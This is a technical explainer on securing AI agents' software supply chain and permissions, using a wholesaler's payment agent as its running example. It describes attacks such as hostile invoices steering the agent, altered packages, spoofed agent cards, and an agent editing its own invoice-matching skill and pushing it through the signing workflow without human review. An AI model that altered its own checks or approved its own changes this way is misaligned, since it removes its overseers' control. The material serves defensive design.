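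OPA's token can include the signing time and the issuer's name, but OPA checks neither when it verifies a bundle. An attacker who controlled the wholesaler's policy server could therefore send the old bundle with the 5,000-euro limit, and OPA would activate it.

Keeping the previous bundle after a failed check protects the wholesaler from an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can corrupt downloads delay a stricter policy. If the wholesaler lowered the limit to 200 euros after a theft, the attacker could keep OPA allowing 1,000 until someone responded to the error.

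The default for unsigned bundles is probably the greater risk in practice. OPA rejects signed bundles when it has no verification settings, so an operator who signs every bundle but forgets to configure verification will notice, while one who never set up signing gets no warning. Microsoft's proposal has a similar gap because the toolkit would still load its built-in policy templates without a bundle or a trust file.

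### A valid signature on the wrong rule

A policy can have a genuine signature and still be wrong, even if nobody attacks the gateway. If the finance manager types an extra zero when preparing version 2.2.0, the department signs the bundle, the log records it, and the gateway loads a limit of 10,000 euros instead of 1,000. A policy can also become wrong without any edit, for example when criminals take over the bank account of a supplier on the approved list.

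Testing a policy before signing it can catch some of these mistakes. Microsoft describes a proposed interface called AGT Studio that would let an operator replay actions under a different policy and compare two versions of a bundle. The wholesaler could run September's payment requests through versions 2.1.0 and 2.2.0. If the new version allowed an 800-euro payment that the old one had refused, a reviewer would have reason to check the limit. The replay would miss a loosened rule for an action that no agent attempted in September, and someone would still have to decide whether each difference was intended.

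The wholesaler could also require a second person to approve each change. OPA currently supports only one signature per bundle, and ADR 0029 describes a single signature from the publisher. The second approval would therefore have to happen before signing, and the gateway could not verify it.

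## Tying a verified package to an authorized run

Even with a verified release and a signed payment policy, the gateway cannot confirm which files the agent is running. The wholesaler can solve this by authorizing one exact set of files under one policy and checking both again just before the agent runs.

Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, distinguishes three links: between an agent and its identity, between an authorization and a request, and between both of these and the program that executes. An agent can have a genuine identity and a valid permission while running altered code. Fernández-Fernández calls the separation between these links a central open problem in the design of secure agents.

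### What the permission has to name

For the accounts-payable agent, the wholesaler could write down the following record before each working day:

```
package      digest of the archive for release 1.4.0
signer       the vendor's release workflow
policy       digest of "payment-limits" 2.1.0
model        digest of the weights, or the exact hosted name
tools        the program behind each tool name
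credentials  references to the mailbox and order-system tokens
limits       1,000 euros a day; a maximum number of model calls
expiry       18:00 today
```

The gateway stores a digest of this record with the agent's grant. Before the agent starts, a launcher outside the agent rebuilds the record from the current files and settings. If the new record's digest differs from the stored one, the launcher does not start the agent.

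The package digest identifies the exact files, but the record must also name the signer so that the wholesaler can find every run that relied on a key it no longer trusts. The tools line has to identify programs, not just tool names, because someone could connect the name "pay" to a program that bypasses the gateway. The record contains only references to credentials because copies of it will end up in logs.

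Including the policy digest in the record prevents a looser policy from taking effect under an old approval, but it also makes the record out of date whenever the supplier list changes. A practical compromise would be to apply stricter rules to a running agent immediately and require a new approval for looser ones.

### From package to run plan in WebAgents

WebAgents, the design by Fenoglio and colleagues, builds such a record for each run. One of its example packages searches for scientific papers and drafts a literature review. The package goes through these steps:

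1. The creator puts the workflow, skills, data formats and tool declarations into an archive and signs their digests. The archive contains no scripts or other programs.
2. The user's runtime inspects the archive without running the workflow. It verifies the signature and checks separately that the user accepts this signer's key.
3. The user grants or refuses each permission and picks a model that meets the package's requirements.
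4. The runtime writes a Run Plan, which fixes the exact package, the signer, the permissions, the model, the program behind each tool and any personal data the user has shared. A separate record adds the task input.
5. Immediately before execution, the runtime verifies the package again and compares the plan with the user's current decisions. If anything has changed, it refuses to run and does not quietly update the plan.
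6. During the run, every model call goes to the model named in the plan, and every tool call passes through a broker. The package cannot choose web addresses, file paths or shell commands. The runtime also counts tokens and calls, and enforces deadlines.

The Run Plan does not itself grant access, so a thief who copied it could not use it to call a tool.

A package can state that it requires a permission without receiving it. WebAir, a fictional airline's package, declares seven tools, including one for buying tickets. In one test configuration, Fenoglio and colleagues approved the connections to all seven tools but shared only the user's travel profile with the package. They withheld the passenger's identity, the payment details and permission to buy, so the package could search for flights but not book them.

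A package's declared requirements still have to be accurate. Earlier versions of the packages failed on a local model because they needed more tokens and time than they declared. Fenoglio and colleagues corrected the packages and left the runtime's checks in place.

The wholesaler could not use WebAgents as it stands. Release 1.4.0 includes a program, which the data-only format does not allow, and WebAgents does not yet support monetary spending limits. A hostile invoice could still cause the agent to misuse any tool that the user had approved.

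### Removing one check at a time

Fenoglio and colleagues tested the design with 716 violations, such as altered packages, expired consent and calls to a model outside the plan. They also ran 295 harmless cases that followed the same paths, to check that the system wasn't simply refusing everything. The full system blocked every violation and accepted every harmless case.

They then repeated the whole suite eight times, disabling a different component each time. For each disabled component, the table gives the share of violations aimed at it that the rest of the system still blocked.

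| Disabled component | Violations aimed at it | Still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Package verification | 191 | 48.7% |
| Publisher trust | 14 | 14.3% |
| User authorization | 34 | 47.1% |
| Compatibility with requirements | 85 | 76.5% |
| Recheck of the plan before the run | 55 | 30.9% |
| Runtime mediation of model and tool calls | 80 | 30.0% |
| Output validation | 196 | 17.9% |
| Resource limits | 61 | 18.0% |

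Neither package verification nor runtime mediation fully made up for the loss of the other. Without package verification, 98 of the 191 package violations succeeded, even though every check on the running agent was still active. Removing runtime mediation let 56 of 80 forbidden calls succeed, although the package had passed verification. The system gave no warning when a violation succeeded. Disabling the recheck also let through 16 of the 34 authorization violations, in which the user's consent had changed or expired before the run.

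This result partly reflects how the test was designed. Fenoglio and colleagues wrote the violations and decided in advance which component should stop each one, so removing a component unsurprisingly let through violations assigned to it. The test does confirm that the other components rarely caught the same violations by chance, but it cannot show how often attackers would attempt any of them.

The overall rates are less informative because they depend on the mix of cases. With runtime mediation disabled, the system still blocked 92.2% of all 716 violations, but only because most of them were unrelated to mediation.

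Blocking all 716 violations is also less impressive than it sounds, because Fenoglio and colleagues had used earlier runs to find and fix a fault in how the runtime counted usage. The tests used simulated models and services, and did not cover a compromised runtime, a rollback to an old release or operating-system isolation. When the tests disabled one type of check, some checks of that type remained active, so removing all of them could let more violations through.

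The checks add little delay. The median time from having the package in memory to starting its first step was 59 milliseconds for a meeting planner, 450 for the literature review and 489 for WebAir, excluding the download and the user's own decisions. The recheck before execution accounted for more than 60% of the delay in each case. Verifying the signature took less than half a millisecond, while checking the package's data formats and internal references took much longer. The literature review ran for 7 to 25 minutes, so the wholesaler could repeat the checks often without adding much to the total time.

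### Signed agent cards and workload identity

WebAgents checks a package on the machine that will run it. An agent elsewhere on the network needs another way to identify the program it is dealing with. A workload identity is a credential that a platform issues to a running program so that other programs can authenticate it. SPIFFE is a common standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them.

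Agents may also exchange agent cards, documents in which they describe themselves. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains a weakness in relying on workload identity alone. An attacker with access to a card's storage could replace the card with one that sends other agents' requests to a false address, and the program serving it would still have a genuine identity.

Red Hat therefore has the build service sign each card through Sigstore and attach SLSA provenance. Rossoctl, Red Hat's open-source program for managing agents on a cluster, checks this signature when it reads the card. It also uses SPIRE to check that the card belongs to the program serving it. If the wholesaler's agent asked another company's agent for a delivery date, these checks would connect the other agent's card to a known build and a running program.

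One gap in this connection is that Rossoctl accepts cards with no Sigstore signature even when it enforces the checks, because Red Hat wants to let teams adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace a card could therefore leave out the signature. Operators should set a date after which unsigned cards stop working.

The other gap is that the signature covers the card but not the program, so a genuine card could describe an agent whose code someone has altered. An experimental SPIRE feature refuses an identity to any program whose container image (the packaged files it runs from) is unsigned. Red Hat presents the whole design as work in development, not a supported product.

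### Google's check before a program gets its credentials

Google has long used a similar check on ordinary software. Its cluster manager, Borg, starts programs across the company's data centers and gives each one a certificate for contacting other services. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, before starting a program, Borg checks whether its code and configuration meet the policy for the identity it will use. By default, this policy requires code from a specified place in Google's source repository and a build with signed provenance. If the check fails, even an employee with permission to run the program cannot start it.

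A certificate ties the verified package to the authorized run. An unapproved program never receives the certificate, so it cannot use the certificate's identity to reach customer data. Google attaches the policy to the identity, so the same code can run under different rules for different jobs. Command-line settings also go through review, because a changed setting can be as dangerous as changed code.

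The check after startup is weaker. Google compares running programs with the latest policies at least once a day, but if a program no longer complies, Google only notifies the owner. Staff can bypass the first check in an emergency if they give a reason, and Google logs the bypass and alerts its security team.

Google last updated that description in May 2024. In *How Google Does It*, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) report that Google still uses Binary Authorization, on a system that starts more than four billion containers a week. Google first ran the policies without blocking anything and found that its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. It now usually enforces policies on new projects from the start. Lees and Chuvakin advise other companies to begin with a trial period, much as Red Hat does, but Google's experience suggests keeping it short.

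### Remote attestation

All these checks rely on the host's own software to report what it has loaded. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation that compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions just before calling the model. The check runs in the same process as the rest of the system, so an attacker who controlled that process could make the check report the expected values. The simulation also does not repeat the check when the request later reaches other agents.

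Remote attestation replaces the host's word with evidence signed by hardware. One common source is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains, records the software a machine loads as it starts. The chip has measurement registers that programs cannot overwrite. They can only extend a register, using this formula:

```
new value = H(old value || digest of the next component)
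```

Suppose the register starts at R0, a string of zeros. The machine then measures the operating system (d1), the agent's program (d2) and its system prompt (d3):

```
R1 = H(R0 || d1)
R2 = H(R1 || d2)
R3 = H(R2 || d3)
```

The machine has to measure each component before running it. Otherwise a harmful program could start first and report a false digest. If an attacker has changed the system prompt, d3 is different and the register ends at a value other than R3. The attacker cannot set it to R3 without restarting the machine, which begins the measurements again.

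The gateway can use this value to decide whether to give the agent a credential:

1. The gateway sends a new random number, so that nobody can reuse old evidence.
2. The chip signs the number and the register's value.
3. The gateway checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, then recalculates R3 from the digests it expects.
4. If the values match, the gateway issues a credential that works only with a private key held by the attested agent.

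The evidence must also cover that key. Otherwise, an attacker could obtain evidence from a clean machine and use it to get a credential for a different one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) cites two IETF publications, a general architecture for attestation (RFC 9334, 2023) and a token format (RFC 9711, 2025).

Some processors can also attest a confidential virtual machine, which keeps its memory hidden from the host's operator. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that this attestation can cover the agent's runtime and model weights. It also describes the proposed Trusted Agent Platform, which would place several agents in one such machine and combine their digests into a single identity.

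#### What the measurements miss after startup

R3 reflects the components that the machine measured as it loaded them. Like the results of the installer's file checks, it does not change when the agent reads a hostile invoice or a tool's remote code changes. It also stays the same if an attacker exploits a flaw to alter the program in memory. If the agent installs a skill later, R3 changes only if the harness measures the skill before loading it.

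*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to extend attestation to behavior. Its system, AEGIS, attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a high-performance computing cluster fit limits derived from the agent's authorized job. It also compares actions across agents in the cluster, which could reveal a pattern that no single agent shows. This is closer to the gateway's task, but a report about an action already taken cannot prevent it.

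The hardware can also be faulty. On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Release notes* for confidential virtual machines reported a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel TDX, one of the main technologies used to run these machines. A gateway should therefore check the firmware version in the evidence and refuse versions with known flaws.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original 2024 design. The user's device checks that each server's attested measurements match a release in a public transparency log, then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it. A server running altered software cannot decrypt the request.

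The device combines attestation with a log to decide who may receive the user's data. The wholesaler could protect a credential the same way by encrypting the mailbox token so that only a machine running release 1.4.0 could decrypt it.

Apple also makes the measurements more useful after startup by preventing its servers from loading additional code while running and giving administrators no remote shell. This design suits a service that answers one request and then deletes the data. An agent that installs skills as it works would have to restart, or at least be measured again, after each installation.

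The log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected a release before it handles requests. Apple commits to publishing the software within 90 days of adding it to the log or when a later update is available, whichever comes first. Even published and attested software can contain mistakes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) records a flaw in server software releases before 5E290.3 that could let an attacker with privileged network access obtain sensitive information. A server running one of those releases could still pass attestation.

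In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so one faulty or dishonest vendor's attestation should not be enough to pass the check. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware in use. It planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud during a summer preview, and has commissioned an outside audit of the controls over its server setup system.

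### Withdrawing release 1.4.0 from running agents

Suppose the vendor finds a serious flaw in release 1.4.0 on Wednesday and posts a signed withdrawal at 14:00. Installers that read the notice will then refuse the release. But the wholesaler's agent is already installed and running, so their refusal does not affect it.

*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each site keeps a folder of the keys it accepts for robot software. An operator revokes a publisher by deleting its key. In 1,000 simulated attempts, the strict version of the installer refused every package from a revoked publisher. But this protection works only if the operator deletes the key at every site, and the installer does not check software that is already running. Deleting the vendor's key would also block the repaired release, 1.4.1, if the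 vendor signed it with the same key. The wholesaler should instead withdraw the digest of 1.4.0.

The recheck in WebAgents would catch a withdrawal that reached the runtime between the user's approval and the start of the run. Fenoglio and colleagues leave continuously running agents and revocation in wider registries to future work.

For payments, the gateway can check the withdrawal list itself. The stored record shows that the agent runs release 1.4.0, so the gateway can refuse the next payment as soon as its copy of the list includes that release's digest. If it updates its copy every five minutes, it will refuse payments by 14:05.

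Other services may not check the list. The wholesaler's order system, for example, might accept any request with a valid credential. For such a service, the wholesaler needs credentials that expire quickly, and the program that issues them must check the withdrawal list before every renewal. The longest delay is then

```
delay = list update interval + credential lifetime + clock error
```

Suppose the issuer updates its list every five minutes, credentials last an hour, and the order system's clock may be a minute slow. In the worst case, the issuer updates its list just before 14:00 and renews the agent's credential just before the next update at 14:05. The order system could then accept that credential until 15:06.

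| Credential lifetime | Longest delay after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 24 hours 6 minutes |
| No expiry | No limit |

This calculation fails if the issuer renews a credential merely because the old one is still valid, since a withdrawn agent could then continue indefinitely. The order system also has to end open connections when a credential expires, and the agent must not hold another credential that lasts longer. A check like Google's daily one doesn't limit the delay, because the program keeps running until its owner responds.

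The credential lifetime also affects how much the agent could spend. If the gateway relied on expiry alone and the delay ran past midnight, as it well could with a 24-hour credential, the agent could use two daily limits, or 2,000 euros in total.

Very short credential lifetimes make agents more vulnerable to issuer outages. If credentials last five minutes, a ten-minute outage will stop every agent that depends on the issuer. For the wholesaler, a one-hour lifetime is probably acceptable for looking up orders, since the gateway can stop payments much sooner.

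Stopping the agent does not reverse its earlier actions. The wholesaler still has to compare the gateway's records with the bank statement and find any payments that were in progress when the agent stopped. When the wholesaler installs release 1.4.1, it has to approve a new record with the new digest. The gateway should carry over the amount already spent that day, because otherwise each update would give the agent another 1,000 euros to spend.

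## Controlling changes an agent makes to itself

When the wholesaler approves release 1.4.1, its record describes the agent as it is that morning. Suppose a listed supplier in Zurich then sends an invoice for 600 Swiss francs. The agent can't convert the amount to euros, so it asks to install a currency-conversion skill. Once the harness loads the skill, the model has new instructions and a new script. The vendor hasn't signed this combination of parts, and the wholesaler hasn't approved it. The signature on release 1.4.1 is still valid because the original files haven't changed.

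Agents have many tools they could add. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, or about 11,000 a month. They recommend a new approval, or new limits on the agent's permissions, whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's interface. They also list a change of prompt or model among the reasons to revoke an agent's credentials.

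### Which changes need approval

Some parts of the agent are identity-bearing, meaning that if one changes, the wholesaler is no longer running the agent it approved. But ordinary memory changes with almost every invoice, and requiring approval for each note would make the agent useless.

| Change | How the wholesaler could treat it |
|---|---|
| New skill, edited system prompt, different model, changed program | New approval and a new record |
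| New tool, or an existing tool name connected to another program | New approval and a new record |
| New account, key or other outside resource | Held back until a separate check |
| Standing instruction saved in memory | The same as an edit to the system prompt |
| Fact about an invoice saved in memory | No approval, but the fact cannot authorize an action |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart because the same sentence can work as a fact or as an instruction, depending on how the model uses it. Suppose the agent notes that "invoices from Keller never carry an order number". This may be accurate, but next month the model may treat it as a reason to pay Keller without looking for an order. Notes that are harmless on their own can also have this effect in combination. If another note records that the finance manager dislikes late payments, the two might lead the agent to skip the order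 check, although neither tells it to.

The harness can avoid some of these judgments by storing facts in fixed fields. A field for a supplier's usual currency can hold "CHF" but not a sentence. Any free text that is kept beyond one session would then count as part of the prompt and need approval. This makes the agent less flexible, but invoice processing needs little free text.

Another approach is to record the source of each note. Surapani and colleagues keep one record of who holds authority and a separate one of where content came from, and they put memory entries in the second. A note can then influence a request without giving the request any authority. But they consider tracking untrusted content through summaries and memory an open problem. If the agent condenses ten invoices into one note, the system may lose track of which invoice supplied an account number, so the gateway still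 has to compare that number with the supplier list.

If someone plants false notes, the wholesaler can suspend the agent while inspecting its memory. Surapani and colleagues distinguish suspension from retirement and deletion, partly so that the audit records survive.

### Holding a new key in quarantine

The currency skill needs daily exchange rates from a service that issues a free API key to each customer. The installer can check the skill's files as it would check any release, but those checks don't cover the key.

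*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* addresses this second problem. Zhu and Wang exclude ordinary tool installation unless it creates something outside the agent, such as an account, a credential or another agent. The key brings the currency skill within their scope. A broker, a program that the agent cannot control, would handle it as follows:

1. Proposal: the agent asks for a key. The broker checks that the wholesaler allows this provider and purpose, and sets the most that the key may permit, which here is reading exchange rates.
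2. Reservation: the broker sets aside any money or quota that the purchase needs.
3. Dispatch: the broker saves the request and sends it with an identifier that stays the same if it has to try again. A lost reply therefore does not lead to a second key.
4. Quarantine: the broker puts the returned key in a vault that the agent cannot read.
5. Resolution: the broker asks the provider what the key can actually do.
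6. Activation: the broker decides whether the agent may use this key together with everything it already holds.

The quarantine fails if the key reaches the agent some other way. For example, the service might email keys to new customers, and the broker might register with the address that receives the wholesaler's invoices. The agent reads that mailbox, so it would have the key before any check. The broker has to register with an address whose mailbox the agent cannot read.

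#### Finding out what the key allows

Suppose the service returns an administrator key, which can read rates but can also create more keys and send alerts to any web address. Every check on the purchase still passes, because the order was for a free rates plan, the price was zero and the receipt is genuine.

Zhu and Wang prove that the purchase record alone cannot show whether a key is acceptable. A read-only key and an administrator key can have identical records, but only the read-only key is acceptable. A check based only on the record gives the same result for both, so it is wrong about one of them. The broker has to inspect the key after delivery, unless the provider guarantees in advance a limit on what the key can do.

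If the provider doesn't report whether the key can create other keys, the broker treats the key as able to create them. If other missing information has no safe default, the broker keeps the key in quarantine.

#### Checking it against what the agent already holds

In simplified form, the broker activates the key only if both of these conditions hold:

```
new ⊑ limit
Safe(held ∪ {new})
```

The symbol ⊑ means "permits no more than", `held` is the set of permissions the agent already has, and `Safe` is the wholesaler's rule for the whole set. The second condition catches unsafe combinations that would pass if each permission were checked on its own. For example, this agent can already read the supplier list. A key for sending alerts to any web address might be acceptable for an agent with no confidential data, but this agent could use it to send the list to a stranger.

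Zhu and Wang require that removing or narrowing a permission never makes a safe set of permissions unsafe. The wholesaler can therefore withdraw a key without first checking whether the remaining permissions are still allowed together.

A key counts towards the set until the provider confirms that nobody can use it. If the wholesaler allows one exchange-rate key and the agent cancels a paid plan, the refund restores the money, but the old key may still work. The broker therefore refuses a second key until it has evidence that the first no longer works. Spending limits would not catch an agent that held two working keys after a refund, or one that collected several free accounts.

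#### Activation and later use

The provider might widen the key's role between the check and the activation, or the agent might request two keys that are acceptable separately but not together. The broker therefore repeats the checks in the same database transaction that marks the approval as used and records the key as active. If the first of the two keys becomes active, the second fails because the set of active keys has changed.

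The agent receives a handle only after that. The handle is a reference that works only through the broker, and the key stays in the vault. If the broker crashes after activation but before it delivers the handle, it recovers the same handle from the stored record and does not activate the key again.

Each use then needs a single-use permit, much like the gateway's permit for a payment. Zhu and Wang require the system to use up the permit and accept the action in a single step. An outside service that doesn't support these permits cannot take part in that step, so an action could be repeated. That matters little when the action is reading an exchange rate, but it would be serious for a payment.

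### Tests on scripted cases

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 scripted cases covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at use. In the last 10, the resource had already passed activation, so a design with no checks after activation would have missed them. A separately written checker reached the same result in every case and rejected 89 deliberately altered records.

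For comparison, six simpler checks looked only at information such as the price, the access scope or the signed order. Each accepted all 60 cases, including the 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang built the cases to pass those checks, so the result illustrates what such checks can miss but doesn't measure how often real products fail.

A further test used components of two coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. The broker created each container without starting it, inspected its settings and then decided whether to start it. Both harmless runs finished. None of the 16 unsafe runs, which included changes to the settings after approval and attempts to reuse a permit, led to an unauthorized start request.

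No language model chose the actions in these tests, and no outside company supplied the resources. It is doubtful that real providers would supply enough information. Zhu and Wang identified 39 pieces of information needed for an activation decision and looked for them in 32 excerpts from four agent protocols and a benchmark of autonomous replication. They classified the information as unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 pairings of a piece of information with an excerpt, and no excerpt contained all 39 pieces.

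The broker would have to get the rest from each provider. If the exchange-rate service can't report what a key can do, the currency skill never gets a key. An employee could create a restricted key by hand, or the wholesaler could choose a source of rates that needs no key.

### Tying credentials to the configuration

The agent also holds credentials for the mailbox and the order system, and the wholesaler issued them to an agent without the currency skill. The check before startup will notice the new skill at the next launch, but an agent that runs for weeks may not restart soon. To cover that period, the issuer can put a digest of the agent's configuration inside each credential:

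```
c = H(system prompt, model identifier, tool list)
```

The tool list includes the skills and the full tool definitions. The three fields go into one canonical record before hashing. At each request, the receiving service compares the credential's c with the current c. Adding the currency skill to the list changes c, so the old credentials stop working until the issuer replaces them. Zhu and Wang mention a related design, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, which ties tool manifests to cryptographic identities and detects tools that change after authorization.

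A component outside the agent has to calculate the current value, because an agent whose code had been altered could report the approved value instead.

Frequent updates are the main practical difficulty. Suppose the agent has 12 tools and skills, and each changes once a month. If each change cancels the credentials and approval takes half a day, the agent loses six working days a month. The wholesaler can avoid this by approving the new configuration while the old one is still running, and by grouping routine updates into one weekly change. The wholesaler should not have the issuer replace credentials automatically whenever c changes, because the agent could then alter itself freely and still receive valid credentials.

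Small details can also break the match. For example, if the harness writes the current date into the system prompt, c changes every day. The issuer could hash the prompt with a blank in place of the date, but the harness must then accept only a date there, or an attacker could fill the blank with an instruction.

A hosted model is harder to cover, because the wholesaler has only its name. If the provider changes the weights but keeps the name, c stays the same and every credential remains valid. A provider that promises fixed, dated versions reduces this risk. Running the same test invoices every morning might reveal a large change in behaviour, but probably not a subtle one.

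### Who may approve and sign a change

This binding fails if the agent can approve its own new configuration. Suppose the wholesaler lets the agent write skills in a company repository and start the release workflow. The agent edits the invoice-matching skill so that it accepts invoices without an order, then starts the workflow. Sigstore issues a certificate to the workflow, which signs the new skill. The signature is valid and the provenance is accurate, but nobody other than the agent has reviewed the change.

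Three separate authorities would prevent this:

| Role | At the wholesaler | What it must be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | The agent writes the change and explains it | Approve the change, start the signing job, or edit the workflow or the list of approvers |
| Approver | The finance manager accepts or refuses one exact digest | Change the files after approving them |
| Signer | A signing service checks the approval and signs that digest | Sign anything without an approval |

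The approval has to specify a digest. If it specified only a branch or version number, the agent could add another edit before the signer ran. The signer also has to run outside the build, because build steps may execute code that the agent wrote, and that code could publish by itself, as the malware did at TanStack.

Separating roles does little good if the agent can act as the approver. An agent that works in the finance manager's logged-in browser could click the approval button itself, so approval should require something the agent can't access, such as a hardware key. A second agent is a weak substitute for the manager, especially if it uses the same model, because the same text may mislead both.

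The more code agents write, the harder it is for people to review it all. If an agent proposed 40 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to review, the finance manager would need ten hours a day. Surapani and colleagues warn that people approve mechanically when they get too many requests, but may see a problem only after an irreversible step if they get too few. They suggest showing the reviewer the exact operation, its target, the data involved and the sources that influenced the request, and offering a small set of possible answers. For a new skill, the finance manager could see that it will contact one new web address and read one folder, though this summary helps only if it is complete.

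### Proving what a skill can do

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how to establish that a skill stays within its declared capabilities. This would define "formal", the highest verification level in Metere's signed skill format. Metere treats a skill's scripts separately from the model that calls them, because an analyser can work out what a script may do but not what a model will request.

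For the scripts, he proposes abstract interpretation, a technique that examines a program using summaries of its possible inputs. For example, the summary "any address under example.com" can stand for thousands of web addresses. The analysis may list effects that never happen, but it must not miss one that could:

```
actual effects ⊆ calculated effects ⊆ declared capabilities
```

If a script can build and run new code as it goes, the analysis assumes that it could do anything, and the check fails.

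In Metere's worked example, a skill declares that it contacts addresses under one domain and reads a cache folder, but the analysis finds that its script also writes to the folder. The skill's author then has to declare the write or remove it. A currency skill that saved yesterday's rates without declaring the write would have the same problem.

Every tool call the model makes has to pass through a dispatcher that accepts only the declared capabilities. A third check searches all possible sessions up to a fixed length for a change without a matching approved entry in the log. That length should cover the calls between the runtime's own comparisons of its log with the actual changes, typically about 100 calls.

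Together, these methods support the conclusion that only declared actions take effect, provided that the analyser misses nothing in the scripting language, no call bypasses the dispatcher and the runtime works correctly. Metere's formal definition is stricter because it also covers requests that the runtime refuses. A model can always request an undeclared action, so his proof doesn't establish the property as he defines it.

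The published software is weaker than the theory. It examines scripts by searching for fixed text patterns, which can miss effects that a sound analysis would include. In Ji and colleagues' tests, rewritten skills usually evaded such searches. For the session search, the software tries every sequence of calls. A skill with three capabilities has four kinds of call at each step, counting all undeclared calls as one kind. That gives 65,536 sequences of eight calls, which is easy to search, but about 10^60 sequences of 100 calls, which is too many. Metere says operators can substitute stronger tools for these parts.

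The runtime repeats the checks at startup instead of relying on the publisher's result. The paper is inconsistent about what happens when a check fails. In one passage the runtime refuses to load a skill whose effects have changed, but in another it lowers the skill to "declared". Refusal is safer because a skill at the lower level still receives automatic approvals.

Even a perfect proof would not show that the skill converts currencies correctly. If 600 francs are worth 640 euros and the skill returns 740, it is still within its declared capabilities, and the gateway may allow the payment because the total is below the daily limit. The skill could also leak the supplier list by including it in a request to the exchange-rate service, which it is allowed to contact. The wholesaler can prevent this by giving the script only an amount and two currency codes, with no access to the supplier list.

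## Passing permissions from one agent to another

An agent can get help from another agent instead of adding a skill to itself. At the end of the month, 60 invoices are waiting, and the accounts-payable agent asks to start a worker. The worker needs some permissions, but if the agent shared its own gateway credential, the worker could do everything the agent can, and the gateway couldn't tell them apart.

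### The confused deputy

A helper can also have permissions that its caller lacks. Suppose the wholesaler's reporting agent may read every finance file, including salaries, while the worker may read only invoices. The worker asks the reporting agent for all payments to anyone named Keller, which is the name of both a supplier and an employee. The file server returns the employee's salary because the reporting agent is allowed to read it, and the reporting agent passes it on to the worker. This is called the confused deputy problem, in which a helper uses its own permissions to carry out a request that its caller had no right to make.

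Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

Signing the compiler would not have prevented this. Its code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when they gave the compiler permission to write to that folder. At the wholesaler, the salary would still leak even if the worker and the reporting agent were both unaltered releases from honest vendors.

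Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, with no way to specify which one it was using. His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it. The compiler would keep a separate capability for writing its statistics.

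Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of this problem, because the agent uses its user's authority to follow instructions written by a stranger.

### Effective authority along a chain

Attenuation limits what a helper can receive. If K[i] is the set of permissions at step i of a delegation chain, then:

```
K[i+1] ⊆ K[i]
```

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds an authorization system on this rule. Most systems check the permissions of a single caller. Tallam's system checks a "composite principal", which is the whole chain from the person who gave the first permission to the agent now acting. Each step records the holder, the permissions, the time of the delegation and how long it lasts. The delegator signs the step, so nobody can alter it unnoticed. The acting agent's effective authority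 is the intersection of all the steps:

```
K* = K'[0] ∩ K'[1] ∩ ... ∩ K'[n]
```

K'[i] is K[i] without its expired permissions. The agent can therefore use a permission only if every step contains it and it has not expired at any step. A program that skips expired steps instead of treating them as empty sets can wrongly allow permissions, because removing a set from an intersection can make the result larger.

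Suppose the accounts-payable agent has spent 300 euros today and has 700 left. At 14:00 it starts a worker that may read invoices and pay one supplier, Keller, up to 200 euros. The worker then starts its own helper and gives it the same permissions.

| Holder | May read | May pay | Limit | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoices and orders | Any listed supplier | 700 euros | 18:00 |
| Worker | Invoices | Keller | 200 euros | 16:00 |
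| Helper | Invoices | Keller | 200 euros | 16:00 |
| Effective authority of the helper | Invoices | Keller | 200 euros | 16:00 |

The chain begins with the finance manager, whose wider permissions do not change the result. For amounts, the intersection is the lowest limit, here min(700, 200, 200) = 200 euros. When the helper asks to pay Keller 300 euros, the gateway refuses, even though the agent could still make that payment. The gateway must also deduct the helper's payments from the worker's 200 euros and the agent's 700, or the worker and helper could spend 200 euros each.

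If the worker tried to give the helper a limit of 300 euros, Tallam's system would reject the grant as malformed before the helper could ask for anything. *AgentCap* (2026), another design for agent permissions, has the same rule.

Tallam requires that a delegated permission last no longer than the original, but compares their durations instead of their expiry times. If the worker received a two-hour grant at 14:00 and gave the helper a two-hour grant at 15:30, the helper's grant would meet this requirement but run until 17:30. The intersection corrects this because it no longer includes the worker's permissions after they expire at 16:00.

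#### Whether attenuation prevents the confused deputy

Tallam argues that attenuation rules out the confused deputy, but this is true only if the helper acts under its caller's chain. If the reporting agent's request to the file server includes the worker's chain, the intersection contains no salary files, and the server refuses. But the reporting agent may also have a standing credential for its own work. If it uses that credential to answer the worker, the server doesn't apply the worker's limits.

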